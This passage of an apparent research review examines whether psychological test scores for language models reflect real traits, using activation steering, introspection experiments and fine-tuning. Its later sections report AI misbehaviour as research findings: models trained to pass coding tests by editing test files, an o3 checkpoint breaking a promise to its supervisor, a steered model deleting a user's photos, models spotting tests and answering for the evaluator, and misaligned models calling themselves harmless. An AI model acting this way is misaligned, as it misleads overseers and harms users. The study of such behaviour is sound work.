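| Makes the model agree one point more with everything | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Raises agreeableness by one point | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Makes the model describe itself one point more favourably | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three vectors have the same effect on the forward-only scale. Balanced keying exposes the first, but the questionnaire alone still cannot separate the other two, greater agreeableness and more flattering self-description, because a model that only describes itself more flatteringly will also claim to help others and deny insulting them.

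Balanced keying also fails near the ends of the scale. Suppose the unsteered model gives the most agreeable answer to every item, 5 on the forward-keyed items and 1 on the reverse-keyed ones, and so scores 5. A vector that makes it agree with every item one point more strongly cannot raise the forward-keyed answers, but it raises the reverse-keyed answers to 2, which are scored as 4. The average score falls to 4.5 even though the model's agreeableness hasn't changed. This could easily happen, since recent models tend to score high on the trait. Researchers can reduce the problem by starting from a prompt or persona with middling scores and steering in both directions.

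### Checks for a validating experiment

If stronger injections of a trait vector produce steadily higher scores, and negative injections produce lower ones, the vector is probably not raising scores just by disrupting the model. Researchers who test only one strength can mistake disruption for success. In Srivastav's experiments, steering at the last layer produced very high proportions of Chinese, but the text tended to collapse into repetition. Researchers should therefore check that replies remain coherent across the strengths they use. Even a graded effect doesn't show which attribute is responsible, because a vector for agreeing with everything would also steadily raise scores on the forward-only scale.

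Researchers need a different kind of measure to show that the attribute itself changed, because another questionnaire would share the first one's weaknesses. They could have the steered and unsteered copies reply to a tenant who asks for more time to pay, then have judges rate the replies for kindness without knowing which copy wrote them. If the questionnaire score rises but the replies don't become kinder, the vector has probably changed only how the model describes itself. If the replies become kinder but the score doesn't change, that is evidence against the test, because the attribute seems to have changed without affecting the score.

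When both rise, the vector may still have raised them separately, for example by making all the model's language warmer. Researchers therefore also need to measure rival attributes, such as cheerfulness, favourable self-description and the tendency to agree. If theory holds that agreeable people anger less easily, a real increase in agreeableness should also reduce anger, so requiring no effect on anything else would be too strict. The score should not rise because of attributes that theory treats as irrelevant, and changes in related attributes should be about as large as theory predicts. Researchers can also steer a rival attribute, such as favourable self-description, and measure how much the agreeableness score changes.

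Adding random vectors of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the activations at all. But random vectors are a weak control, because with thousands of dimensions they will rarely point in a direction the model uses. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found that Llama responded selectively to the vector for the task being tested, while Qwen also responded to several other structured vectors of the same length. A better control for an agreeableness vector would use vectors made by the same method from unrelated contrasts, such as formal and informal sentences.

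All these checks test what adding the vector can do. Researchers have to remove the direction to find out whether the model's ordinary answers depend on it.

### Injection without removal

If u is a direction of length 1, removal changes the activations to

h′ = h − (h · u)u

The product h · u is the amount of h that lies along u. If h = (2, −1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), that amount is 0.4, and removal leaves (1.76, −1.32), which has no component along u. Some researchers set the amount to its average value instead of zero. Injection tests whether adding the direction is enough to produce an effect, and both forms of removal test whether the effect depends on that direction.

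Removal needs random controls too, since removing anything might damage the model. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing one direction at all 80 layers of a model reduced derailed replies from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one run and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed replies, respectively. Derailment therefore depended heavily on the first direction, though some replies still derailed without it.

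Often, however, injection works but removal has no effect. Srivastav could shift replies to Chinese prompts towards English by injection at the middle layers, but removing the language direction from the early and middle layers left the proportion of Chinese characters unchanged at 89 per cent. Removing it at the last layer cut the proportion to about 18 per cent.

One explanation is that a model may carry the same information in several places. Suppose, in another invented example, that two activations a and b both equal 1 and the model's answer is 3 plus the larger one. The answer is 4. Removing a changes nothing because b is still there, but adding 1 to a raises the answer to 5. Later layers can also rebuild information removed from an earlier layer, which is why *From Behavior to Mechanism* removed it at every layer.

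Alternatively, the injection may be so strong that it works in a way the model never uses by itself. Suppose the answer is 3 unless a is above 5, in which case the answer rises by the amount over 5. Suppose also that a never exceeds 2 in ordinary use. Deleting a then changes nothing. Adding 5 to an a of 1 raises the answer to 4, but a explains none of the model's usual answers. Shih and colleagues found something similar in tasks such as turning English words into Spanish. In Qwen, their steering vectors were 77 times as large as the natural change in activations and produced 54 per cent of the effect of copying in the correct activations at every remaining layer. In Llama, the vectors were 26 times as large and produced 82 per cent of that effect. Vectors of natural size did very little in either model.

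They also give an example of better evidence. They trained models to track a state that changed with each move in a sequence, then altered the internal record of that state but not the visible text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80 and 91 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent after random edits. This shows that later steps used the altered value. They could run this test because the rules fixed what should happen next. Nobody has comparably exact rules for agreeableness, so testing it the same way would need the kind of theory that Borsboom wants for the balance-scale task.

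If removing a direction does not change a model's scores, the test may still be valid, because the trait may be spread over other directions that the researchers left in place. But the result limits what a successful injection can explain. Suppose again that a model scores 104 as the assistant and 60 as the ruthless landlord, and that injecting a vector along one direction raises the landlord's score. If the 44-point gap remains after researchers remove that direction from both personas, the direction alone does not explain why they score differently. If the gap shrinks, and removing random directions does not shrink it, the direction helps produce a difference that existed before anyone intervened.

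## What have activation-steering experiments shown about test scores and what they measure?

Researchers have steered language models along directions labelled agreeableness, neuroticism, happiness, pain and confidence, and recorded the effect on the models' answers. Steering usually changes the answers, but it is harder to show that the answers change because the labelled attribute has changed.

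### Building and scaling a trait direction

To produce the contrasting statements, Blas and colleagues instructed a Llama model to portray an agreeable person, had it write 35,000 short texts beginning with "I", and kept 500 that were fluent and not too similar to one another. They did the same for a person who was not agreeable. They then computed a trait vector for each layer of a model, equal to half the difference between the layer's average activations for the two sets.

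Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (4, 1) for the agreeable statements and (2, −3) for the others. The vector v is then (1, 2), and the midpoint between the averages is (3, −1). Adding v to the midpoint gives the agreeable average, (4, 1), and subtracting it gives the other average, (2, −3). A strength of α = 1 is therefore comparable across layers, even if activations are far larger at some layers than at others. Researchers who try only a few strengths in raw units, such as 0.4 to 1.5, may never reach the strength that works.

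Blas and colleagues added the vector at one layer at a time while the model was writing its reply. At each layer, they raised α in whole steps until the text stopped being fluent. They then kept the layer and strength with the largest effect.

They also extracted the direction by asking the model whether each statement described it and filling in "Yes" or "No" as its answer. Simple classifiers could separate the resulting activations perfectly in every case, compared with 0.6 per cent of cases for activations from the statements themselves. On an open-ended test, however, the difference between the average "Yes" and "No" activations had the strongest effect in only 1.2 per cent of comparisons, compared with 89.5 per cent for the vectors made from the statements. The classifiers were probably separating "Yes" from "No", so perfect separation does not show that a direction represents the trait.

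### Big Five scores in 14 models

Blas and colleagues steered 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and gave them two tests. In one, the models answered items from the IPIP-NEO-120, reworded in the second person, with a letter from A to E. The other described everyday situations, such as walking home and seeing children throw rocks at a tied-up dog, and asked what the model would do.

They compared steering with Personality Prompting, an established method that describes the desired personality in the prompt. Their index adds a model's average score when steered towards a trait to 6 minus its average when steered away from it. A model that steering does not affect gets 6, and the maximum is 10. On the open-ended test, steering beat prompting in 11 of the 14 models. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 9.3 with steering and 8.5 with prompting. Combining the two methods worked better than either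 alone in every model but the smallest Gemma, where steering produced almost no usable results.

These figures describe the best settings the researchers found. The researchers discarded settings at which a score moved the wrong way. This is reasonable if the aim is to control a model, but it means the results don't show how dependably a trait vector moves a score.

As the steering strength rose from zero to the best setting, the score for the steered trait changed almost linearly. A straight line explained at least 85 per cent of the variation in 89 per cent of the 130 series examined, compared with 41 per cent of the series for traits that were not being steered.

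The effect on open-ended answers generally peaked in the middle layers and was strongest when Blas and colleagues injected the vector at every token. Scores on the questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO-120, showed no such pattern, and they left it out of their later analyses, so their study provides little evidence about it. To rule out response bias on the agreeableness scale, we would also need separate results for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

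Steering one trait also moved the others. In people, agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness, a pattern known as the Big Two. None of the 13 models showed all four of the links expected from this pattern. Steering produced the expected link between agreeableness and conscientiousness in 10 models, between agreeableness and neuroticism in 9, between extraversion and openness in 4, and between conscientiousness and neuroticism in 1.

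Blas and colleagues suggest that the models' representations may differ from human psychology. For anyone who defines a trait by its nomological network, this counts against calling the vectors agreeableness or neuroticism. The evidence against those labels is weaker on the causal-realist view, because the Big Two describes differences between people and need not hold within one respondent.

### Scoring answers with the statements that made the vector

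While searching for the best settings, Blas and colleagues scored the open-ended answers with a classifier that they had trained on the same 1,000 statements that produced the vector. The vector pushes the model towards text like "I like to see the best in others", and the classifier gives such text high marks, so a rise in the score could mean only that steered text resembles the statements. They also gave the classifier each answer without the situation, so it might well rate "I would gladly join in and help them" as agreeable even if the people in question were throwing rocks at a dog.

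Blas and colleagues acknowledge the bias. For the comparison with prompting, they had GPT-5.1 rate the answers and also showed it the situations. This largely removes the circularity from their main result, because choosing settings with a biased classifier does not by itself make a different judge prefer the answers. GPT-5.1 is not fully independent, since it also wrote the situations. They rely on earlier reports that such models judge traits about as well as people do, rather than testing its accuracy themselves. The straight-line results seem to depend on the classifier, because they come from another sweep through the steering strengths.

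Researchers also reason in a circle if they use self-reports to confirm that steering induced an emotion, then use the same steering to validate the self-reports. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) checked its emotion vectors by having steered Qwen2.5 models choose their current emotion from seven labels. When steered at one layer at a time, at the most effective strengths, the models favoured "happiness" when steered towards it at 29 of 88 layers, but "fear" at only 7. The low figure for fear could mean that the vector failed to induce fear or that the models failed to report it.

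### The same situation, two reactions

Agreeable and disagreeable statements may differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in the trait. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, reduced this problem by writing 500 pairs of reactions for each trait, with both reactions in a pair addressing the same situation. They adapted the psychologist David Funder's personality triad, which holds that persons, situations and behaviour can only be understood in relation to one another. They treated a feature inside the model as the "person" and studied its effects on choices in particular situations and on broader social tasks.

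They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The feature they selected for agreeableness was active in 202 of the 500 agreeable reactions and 45 of the disagreeable ones. After they rewrote the reactions with different words and sentence structures, the counts were 224 and 64, so the feature does not depend on particular phrases.

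They selected features partly by steering the model with them and keeping those that visibly shifted the trait in coherent answers to at least one question. It is therefore unsurprising that the selected features can steer the model. The more informative test used new situations from the TRAIT benchmark, in which a user describes a problem and the model recommends one of several actions. The table gives the share of valid replies that recommended a high-trait action.

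| Trait | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 63% | 71% | 78% |
| Conscientiousness | 83% | 87% | 90% |
| Extraversion | 40% | 45% | 66% |
| Neuroticism | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Openness | 52% | 52% | 54% |

All five traits moved in the expected order, though openness hardly moved. Between 94 and 99 per cent of the steered replies were coherent and followed the instructions. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues steered with ordinary difference-of-means vectors. One of these raised the neuroticism score to 93 per cent, but only 14 per cent of the replies were valid, so the score describes only a small share of the model's answers.

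The same features also changed performance on SocialEval, a benchmark of interpersonal abilities. For example, the extraversion feature improved expressive skill and perspective taking but made the model worse at managing details. Zhang and colleagues report that such trade-offs match findings about people. These results come from a different kind of measure, as a validating experiment requires. But there are so many abilities, and so many findings to compare them with, that some matches are likely due to chance.

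Their study used one model. On TRAIT, they compared the features with prompts and other trait vectors, so the results do not show whether an unrelated feature of similar strength would have had similar effects. TRAIT also measures the advice a model gives, and a model can recommend a compromise to a user without being inclined to compromise itself.

### Stated confidence and the chance of being right

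Confidence is easier to check than agreeableness, because if a model says it is 90 per cent sure of its answers, researchers can count how many are correct. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, put each question to three models under 11 prompts that encouraged different levels of confidence. For each question, they took a model's average activations when it stated high confidence and subtracted its average activations when it stated low confidence. Because both averages came from the same question, its topic and difficulty could not explain the difference.

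Steering along the resulting direction had a large, graded effect on stated confidence. On mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's average was 65 per cent without steering, 23 per cent at the strongest negative setting and 99 per cent at the strongest positive one. Vectors made from mathematics problems also changed stated confidence on other subjects. With one of them, Llama's stated confidence on trivia questions ranged from 6 to 77 per cent.

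Miao and Ungar then looked for a direction that predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly, and found one whose readings correlated at .80 with accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B. This direction was nearly at right angles to the one that predicted stated confidence. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. When Miao and Ungar built the two directions from contrasts, the similarity depended on the task. It reached +0.26 if the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 if the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply.

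These results support the causal condition if "How confident are you?" is meant to measure a model's tendency to express confidence, but not if it is meant to measure how likely the model is to be right. Even though the accuracy and confidence directions are at right angles at one layer, later layers could still use the accuracy signal to set stated confidence. Steering along the accuracy direction and checking whether stated confidence changes would test this more directly.

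*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the signal for correct answers in 11 models. Steering along this signal changed the rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points in Qwen2-7B, and erasing it reduced the performance of a detector of false answers to chance. The paper concludes that the signal is both sufficient and necessary. But the erasure shows only that the detector depends on the signal. Showing that the model does too would require erasing it and checking the model's own answers. Cho, Wu and colleagues also say they don't know what the signal's separate dimensions represent, because many sets of axes describe the same space equally well.

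### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Some researchers test self-report directly by injecting a concept into the model and asking whether it notices anything. Because they chose the concept, they know the right answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made a vector for a word such as "bread" by recording activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey told the model in the prompt that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

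When a concept was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named it in about 20 per cent of trials. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. None of the released models Lindsey tested reported an injection in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions. It detected random vectors only at greater strength, and then in 9 of 100 trials.

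Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective if it is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes, does not rely on the model reading its own earlier output, and comes from an internal representation of the state. The causal requirement is close to Borsboom's, applied to a test with one question. The last requirement excludes cases in which the injection just makes the model say a word. As Macar, Yang and colleagues point out in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), it is unsurprising that a model can output "bread" after researchers add a bread direction in a late layer. Correctly reporting whether an injection took place requires more than this. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) made lucky answers less likely by asking models to identify which of ten tokens had received the injection. All three models did better than the 10 per cent expected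 from guessing, which a general tendency to answer "yes" cannot explain.

A model can detect that a concept has been injected without identifying which one. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models. Qwen reported an injection in 54 per cent of coherent replies at the layer where detection was best, but it did not name the right concept in more than 14 per cent at any layer. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple".

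The researchers also asked questions to which the answer should have been no. At many layers, the steered model was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At a layer and strength where it reported its own injections more often, Qwen still agreed 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked about its own injection, so a readiness to agree does not fully explain its answers. The yes-or-no answer may therefore be a valid, if noisy, test of whether something unusual is happening in the activations. The word the model then gives is a much poorer test of which concept the researchers injected.

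A model's denial can also be misleading. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model denied injections in its answers even though its middle layers contained clear signs of having detected them. The model's answers depended on the prompt as well as on its internal state. Adding a document that argued AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

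### Ratings of happiness and silence about pain

Most psychological tests use ratings rather than words. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate their own happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9. They extracted a direction for each state and used it to steer the model and to measure the model's position along that direction during a conversation. Steering changed the rating as intended in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. When a separate model was shown a user's message and two replies, one steered towards the state and one away from it, it could usually identify which reply expressed more of the state, so steering affected behaviour as well as ratings.

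However, a rating was most closely associated with the direction for its own state in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In LLaMA 8B, ratings of happiness followed the direction for interest far more closely than the direction for happiness. Martorell and Bianchi also steered two small models along 20 random directions, and only four of the eight effects they checked were larger than the effects of all the random directions.

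Asking the question also changed the state. It moved the model's position along the direction by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did a question about the length of its last reply. Even where ratings and positions were positively associated, the position before the question explained only 2 per cent of the variance in ratings, compared with about 14 per cent for the position afterwards. On Borsboom's definition, the rating can still be a valid test of both happiness and interest, but it is a poor measure of how happy the model was before the question.

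In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) found a case in which steering changed behaviour but not self-report. The experiment used a "pain" direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had extracted by contrasting descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Ferrara injected it while models worked on neutral tasks, then asked them to choose what had changed from five answers: pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotion, or nothing. Qwen2.5-32B did not choose pain in any of 2,880 trials with the pain direction.

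The information was present in the activations, where a simple classifier could tell pain from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy at the point where the model began its report. Models also learned to report the state almost perfectly after a little training. The pain vector affected what Qwen2.5-32B did as well as what it reported. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials with the pain vector and in 16 to 29 per cent with the sadness vector. If the pain vector changed a real attribute, self-report is not a valid test of that attribute in these models.

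But the attribute may not be pain. When Ferrara steered a Llama model and had it complete the words "I feel:", none of the completions mentioned physical pain, and at higher steering strengths nearly all contained words such as "guilty" or "worthless". If the direction represents something more like self-reproach, the model was right not to choose "pain". An answer that nothing had changed would still be wrong, and the unmodified Qwen2.5-32B gave that answer in all 17,640 of its reports.

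### Does a "good outcome" direction measure valence?

Earlier research had found directions related to reward in models trained on mazes and interpreted them as a functional kind of welfare. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction that separates good outcomes from bad ones and examined in detail whether it measures valence, here meaning how good or bad the outcome is.

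Their main model, Qwen3-4B, made fifteen moves through an 11-by-11 text maze. At a fixed point, an unavoidable wind carried it to a square worth either plus or minus 15 points. In some runs, a message three moves earlier announced where the wind would take it. Each of these runs was paired with one that had the same wind and outcome but no announcement. In both kinds of run, a receipt then stated the change in score, as a number or in a sentence. The researchers subtracted the average activations after bad outcomes from those after good ones, and tested the resulting direction on mazes they had not used to compute it.

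If the direction measures the valence of the outcome, its reading should not depend on the wording of the receipt. Li and colleagues calculated the probability that the reading is higher for a random good outcome than for a random bad one, which is 0.5 by chance. For a direction built from numeric receipts, the probability was 0.670 on numeric receipts and 0.648 on verbal ones, so the direction kept 87 per cent of its margin over chance. The other models kept at least as much. Qwen3-4B kept 69 per cent with a direction built from verbal receipts and read on numeric ones.

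The reading depended on the announcement, which should not affect it either. A direction built from announced runs scored 0.830 on announced runs but only 0.580 on unannounced runs with the same numeric receipt, so it kept 24 per cent of its margin above 0.5. No model kept more than 55 per cent.

Li and colleagues then edited recorded transcripts, replacing only the announcement with the one from the run with the opposite outcome. One turn after the wind, this slightly reversed the average difference between good and bad outcomes. Swapping the sentence about where the model had landed removed only 18 per cent of the difference. The direction therefore does not measure the valence of the outcome alone, but it could still measure a state that depends on expectations, as disappointment does in people.

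To test whether the direction affects behaviour, they injected it into unannounced runs at the strength that a real announcement of a bad outcome produces. This avoids the oversized vectors that Shih and colleagues found in other steering experiments. The injection changed 3.8 per cent of the model's actions, while each of eight control directions of the same length changed at most 1 per cent. A real announcement changed about 41 per cent, so the injection reproduced only a small part of its effect. At six times the original strength, the direction changed about half of the actions, and random directions changed 3 to 4 per cent.

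Removing the direction, by contrast, barely changed how differently the model acts after announcements of good and bad outcomes. The researchers' measure of this divergence fell only from 0.313 to 0.303, while removing a random direction gave 0.314. Removing the direction did change 8.2 per cent of individual actions, compared with about 0.5 per cent for a random one, so the model apparently uses it for something.

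They removed the direction only where the model was choosing its action, so later layers may have recovered the information from earlier tokens. The result also varies between models. In Gemma, resetting the direction to its average value in unannounced runs lowered the divergence from about 0.51 to 0.45, while removing a random direction left it near 0.51.

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B in mazes by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely, and repeated the tests:

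| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Direction's share of the predictable variation in future reward | 3% | 38% |
| Reduction in divergence when they removed it at three layers | 2% | 19% |
| Margin kept between announced and unannounced runs | 24% | 40% |
| Difference removed by swapping the announcement | 109% | 70% |

After training, the direction predicted future reward much better, and the model's actions depended on it more. We would expect both changes if the direction had come closer to representing value. But its readings still differed between two runs with the same outcome if only one had an announcement. The before-and-after comparison comes from a single training run, so another might give a different result.

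### Which part of the definition the evidence supports

Steering experiments are most directly relevant to the causal condition of the causal-realist definition. The table lists the property for which each experiment supports this condition.

| Study | Checks passed | Checks failed or missing | What the scores or answers respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blas and colleagues | Graded effect, fluent text, a second judge | Other traits moved in unexpected ways; injection only | Something that makes answers sound more like the trait |
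| Zhang and colleagues | Coherent text, new wordings and situations, a second kind of task | Openness barely moved; no unrelated features; injection only | Something that favours high-trait advice |
| Miao and Ungar | Graded effect, new subjects | Almost no overlap with accuracy | A tendency to state high confidence |
| Lindsey | Random vectors, unrelated questions, no false alarms | Most injections went unreported | The presence of an injected concept, in some trials |
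| Martorell and Bianchi | Steering changed both ratings and replies | Ratings not specific to the state; mixed results against random vectors | Several emotional directions at once |
| Ferrara | Control vectors, a change in behaviour | Self-report did not change | For self-report of pain, nothing found |
| Li and colleagues | New wordings, control directions, natural strength | Readings depended on history; removal had little effect before training | Maze actions respond weakly to an outcome-related direction |

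The existence condition is harder to satisfy. A successful injection shows that some property of the activations can affect the answers. To identify that property with agreeableness or valence, researchers need to say in advance what should change it and what should not, as Li and colleagues did with wording and announcements. Zhang and colleagues checked that their features still responded to reworded reactions, but neither personality study tried to separate the trait from a rival attribute that often accompanies it. A vector for agreeableness might also increase the model's tendency to please the user. A sensible test would use a situation in which being kind to a third person means disappointing the user.

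The personality studies also leave open why one respondent scores higher than another. Blas et al. and Zhang et al. steered each model up and down a trait, but neither removed the trait's direction from two personas or models to see whether the gap between their scores shrank. In the one study here that made such a comparison, between announcements in a maze, the gap barely changed until reinforcement learning had made the direction more important to the model's choices.

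## What does fine-tuning a trait into a model show about a test of that trait?

Fine-tuning gives researchers a second way to change a model and see whether its test score changes too. They train copies of one model to differ in some disposition, then give the copies a test they did not use in training. If the copies' scores differ as expected, this is evidence that the disposition affects the test scores.

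Psychologists do something similar when they validate a test on groups that they already believe to differ. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, church members and people who did not go to church scored differently on a questionnaire about attitudes to the church. Going to church is not the same as having a favourable attitude to it, but similar scores would have been a reason to doubt the questionnaire. Such groups also differ in age, upbringing and much else, because nobody assigned people to them at random. Copies of a model start out identical, so systematic differences between them come from the training, but it remains uncertain which attributes the training changed.

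Prompts can create groups too. *MindShift* (2025) put descriptions of psychological tendencies into prompts and gave models the MMPI, a long clinical personality inventory. When the descriptions were strong, the scores of large chat models moved in the expected direction at least 95 per cent of the time, and the paper concludes that the MMPI is a valid test of personality in language models. But a prompt that describes a trait also indicates how to answer questions about it. Fine-tuning can avoid this by training a model on choices without describing the trait.

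### Depressed and suspicious choices

In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B to choose unhealthy responses to everyday scenarios. Another language model wrote 1,000 scenarios based on the criteria for major depression in the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, and 1,000 based on those for paranoid personality disorder. In one paranoia scenario, a neighbour looks at your house, and the paranoid response is to close the blinds because the neighbours are watching you. Each scenario came with two healthy and two unhealthy responses, and the fine-tuned models learned to output only the number of an unhealthy one. A comparison model learned to choose healthy responses.

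Milano and Marocco then gave the models standard questionnaires, including the Beck Depression Inventory and a paranoia scale. They did not sample answers, but added up the probability that a model gave to the answers indicating illness. They also trained two control models, one to choose at random and one to choose negative responses unconnected with the diagnostic criteria. The averages for Qwen were:

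| What the model learned to choose | Depression inventory | Paranoia scale |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy responses | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressed responses | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid responses | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Random responses | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Generally negative responses | 0.82 | 0.66 |

In the first three rows, each kind of training mainly raised the matching score, which seems to strongly support both questionnaires. The last row weakens the case for the depression inventory. Compared with the healthy model, depression training raised the inventory score by 0.75 (to 0.88), but general negativity training raised it by 0.69 (to 0.82), and the confidence intervals for the two scores overlap widely. The paranoia scale did better, because its intervals for the paranoid and negative models do not overlap. Negativity is part of depression, so the negative model may have acquired some of the same disposition,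 but the inventory can't show whether it did.

The training also affected how the models finished sentences. After "I feel", the healthy Llama model's most likely word was "grateful", with a probability of 0.40, and the depressed model's was "tired", at 0.08. This is better evidence that a disposition changed, because the models were trained only to give numbers. But some of the change was unrelated to mood. The two Llama models' next-word probabilities diverged by 0.88 on sentences like "I feel" and by 0.50 on factual ones like "The capital of France is", on a measure where 0 means no divergence.

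Milano and Marocco used the questionnaire scores to show that the training had worked, not to validate the questionnaires, and they warn that nobody has validated these instruments for artificial agents. Citing the training as evidence that the questionnaires work is therefore circular unless the other evidence shows that the training worked. They also acknowledge that the scenarios may reflect a language model's stereotypes of mental illness, that no clinician checked the scenarios, and that they did not examine the models' internals. When asked whether people were trying to harm it, the paranoid model complained that its boss was giving it the silent treatment. A language model has no boss, so the answer seems to describe an imagined human character, and the paranoia may be that character's rather than the model's.

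### A test of reward-seeking

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, worked with OpenAI on a more deliberate attempt at validation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a model does what it believes its grader rewards, even if users or developers want something else. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. Most of the details are in the longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

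The test itself uses fine-tuning. Researchers train one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides, according to which the grader prefers one way of building a list in Python and users prefer another. A second copy learns the reverse. The documents never show a model acting on these preferences. Both copies then write code, and the score is

gap = R₁ − R₂

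R₁ is how often the first copy uses the style that its documents say the grader prefers. R₂ is how often the second copy uses the same style, which its documents say users prefer. If R₁ is 90 per cent and R₂ is 10 per cent, the gap is 80 points in the grader's favour. The researchers trained the copies on documents instead of stating the preferences in a prompt, because models sometimes recognised such prompts as a test and chose what they thought the evaluator wanted.

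To check the test, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They confirmed separately that the training had worked. On new tasks in which these parties disagreed, the models sided with their targets in 67, 72 and 70 per cent of cases, respectively.

The first version of the test failed this check. It taught models only one party's preference at a time, and behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents named. The models' written reasoning showed that they inferred one party's preference from another's. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured one coding style and reasoned that the leadership would want to comply. If the researchers had not known whom each model was trained to please, they could easily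 have mistaken this for a general willingness to please anyone. They therefore changed the test so that every comparison set two parties' preferences against each other.

On short Python tasks, the revised test identified all three targets. For the model trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and users was 81 points. But on the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this result to the model rather than the test, partly because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and partly because this model had learned its target least well. The first reason is convincing, since training did move the gaps towards users. The second is based mainly on the models' self-reports, but in the separate check of behaviour, the user-pleasing model favoured its target at least as often as the others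 did.

Højmark and colleagues had revised their method many times to get reliable results, and a test can come to fit the models used to develop it. Two models trained by Redwood Research, another safety organisation, provide a more independent check. Both had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. For one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points in Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in its version of Kimi K2.5, compared with 2. Redwood had independently judged that the gpt-oss model learned to seek reward more strongly than the Kimi model.

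They also applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and 9 per cent if it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. These results do not validate the test, because they come from a single training run and there is no independent measure of how reward-seeking each version was.

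### Self-description after harmful training

Højmark and colleagues measure what models do, whereas most psychological tests ask respondents to describe themselves. Fine-tuning can show whether self-descriptions change along with behaviour. Several studies use emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

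Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, found that models' reports of their own harmfulness largely agreed with how harmful their answers were. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then retrained them on correct versions. At each stage, they collected ten answers to each of 320 provocative questions and scored the most harmful of the ten. They also asked the models, in four formats, whether they were harmful. In one format, the model had to answer an unrelated question in one language if it was harmful and in another if it was harmless.

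On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of the trivia models' behaviour was 0.71 after the bad training and 0.43 after retraining. Their average ratings of their own harmfulness fell further, from 0.62 to 0.14, so a retrained model could call itself nearly harmless while still giving many harmful answers. Across 15 versions of the models, the rank correlation between behaviour and self-description was 0.79. GPT-4.1 judged how harmful the answers were, so human ratings would be a useful check. Contreras found that models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people.

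In other models, self-description did not always match behaviour. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each resulting model whether it resembled a description of a well-behaved AI or one of a harmful AI. Models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice chose the harmful AI 96 to 100 per cent of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the well-behaved one, although 65 to 97 per cent of their answers were harmful when the researchers took the worst of ten attempts. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar split.

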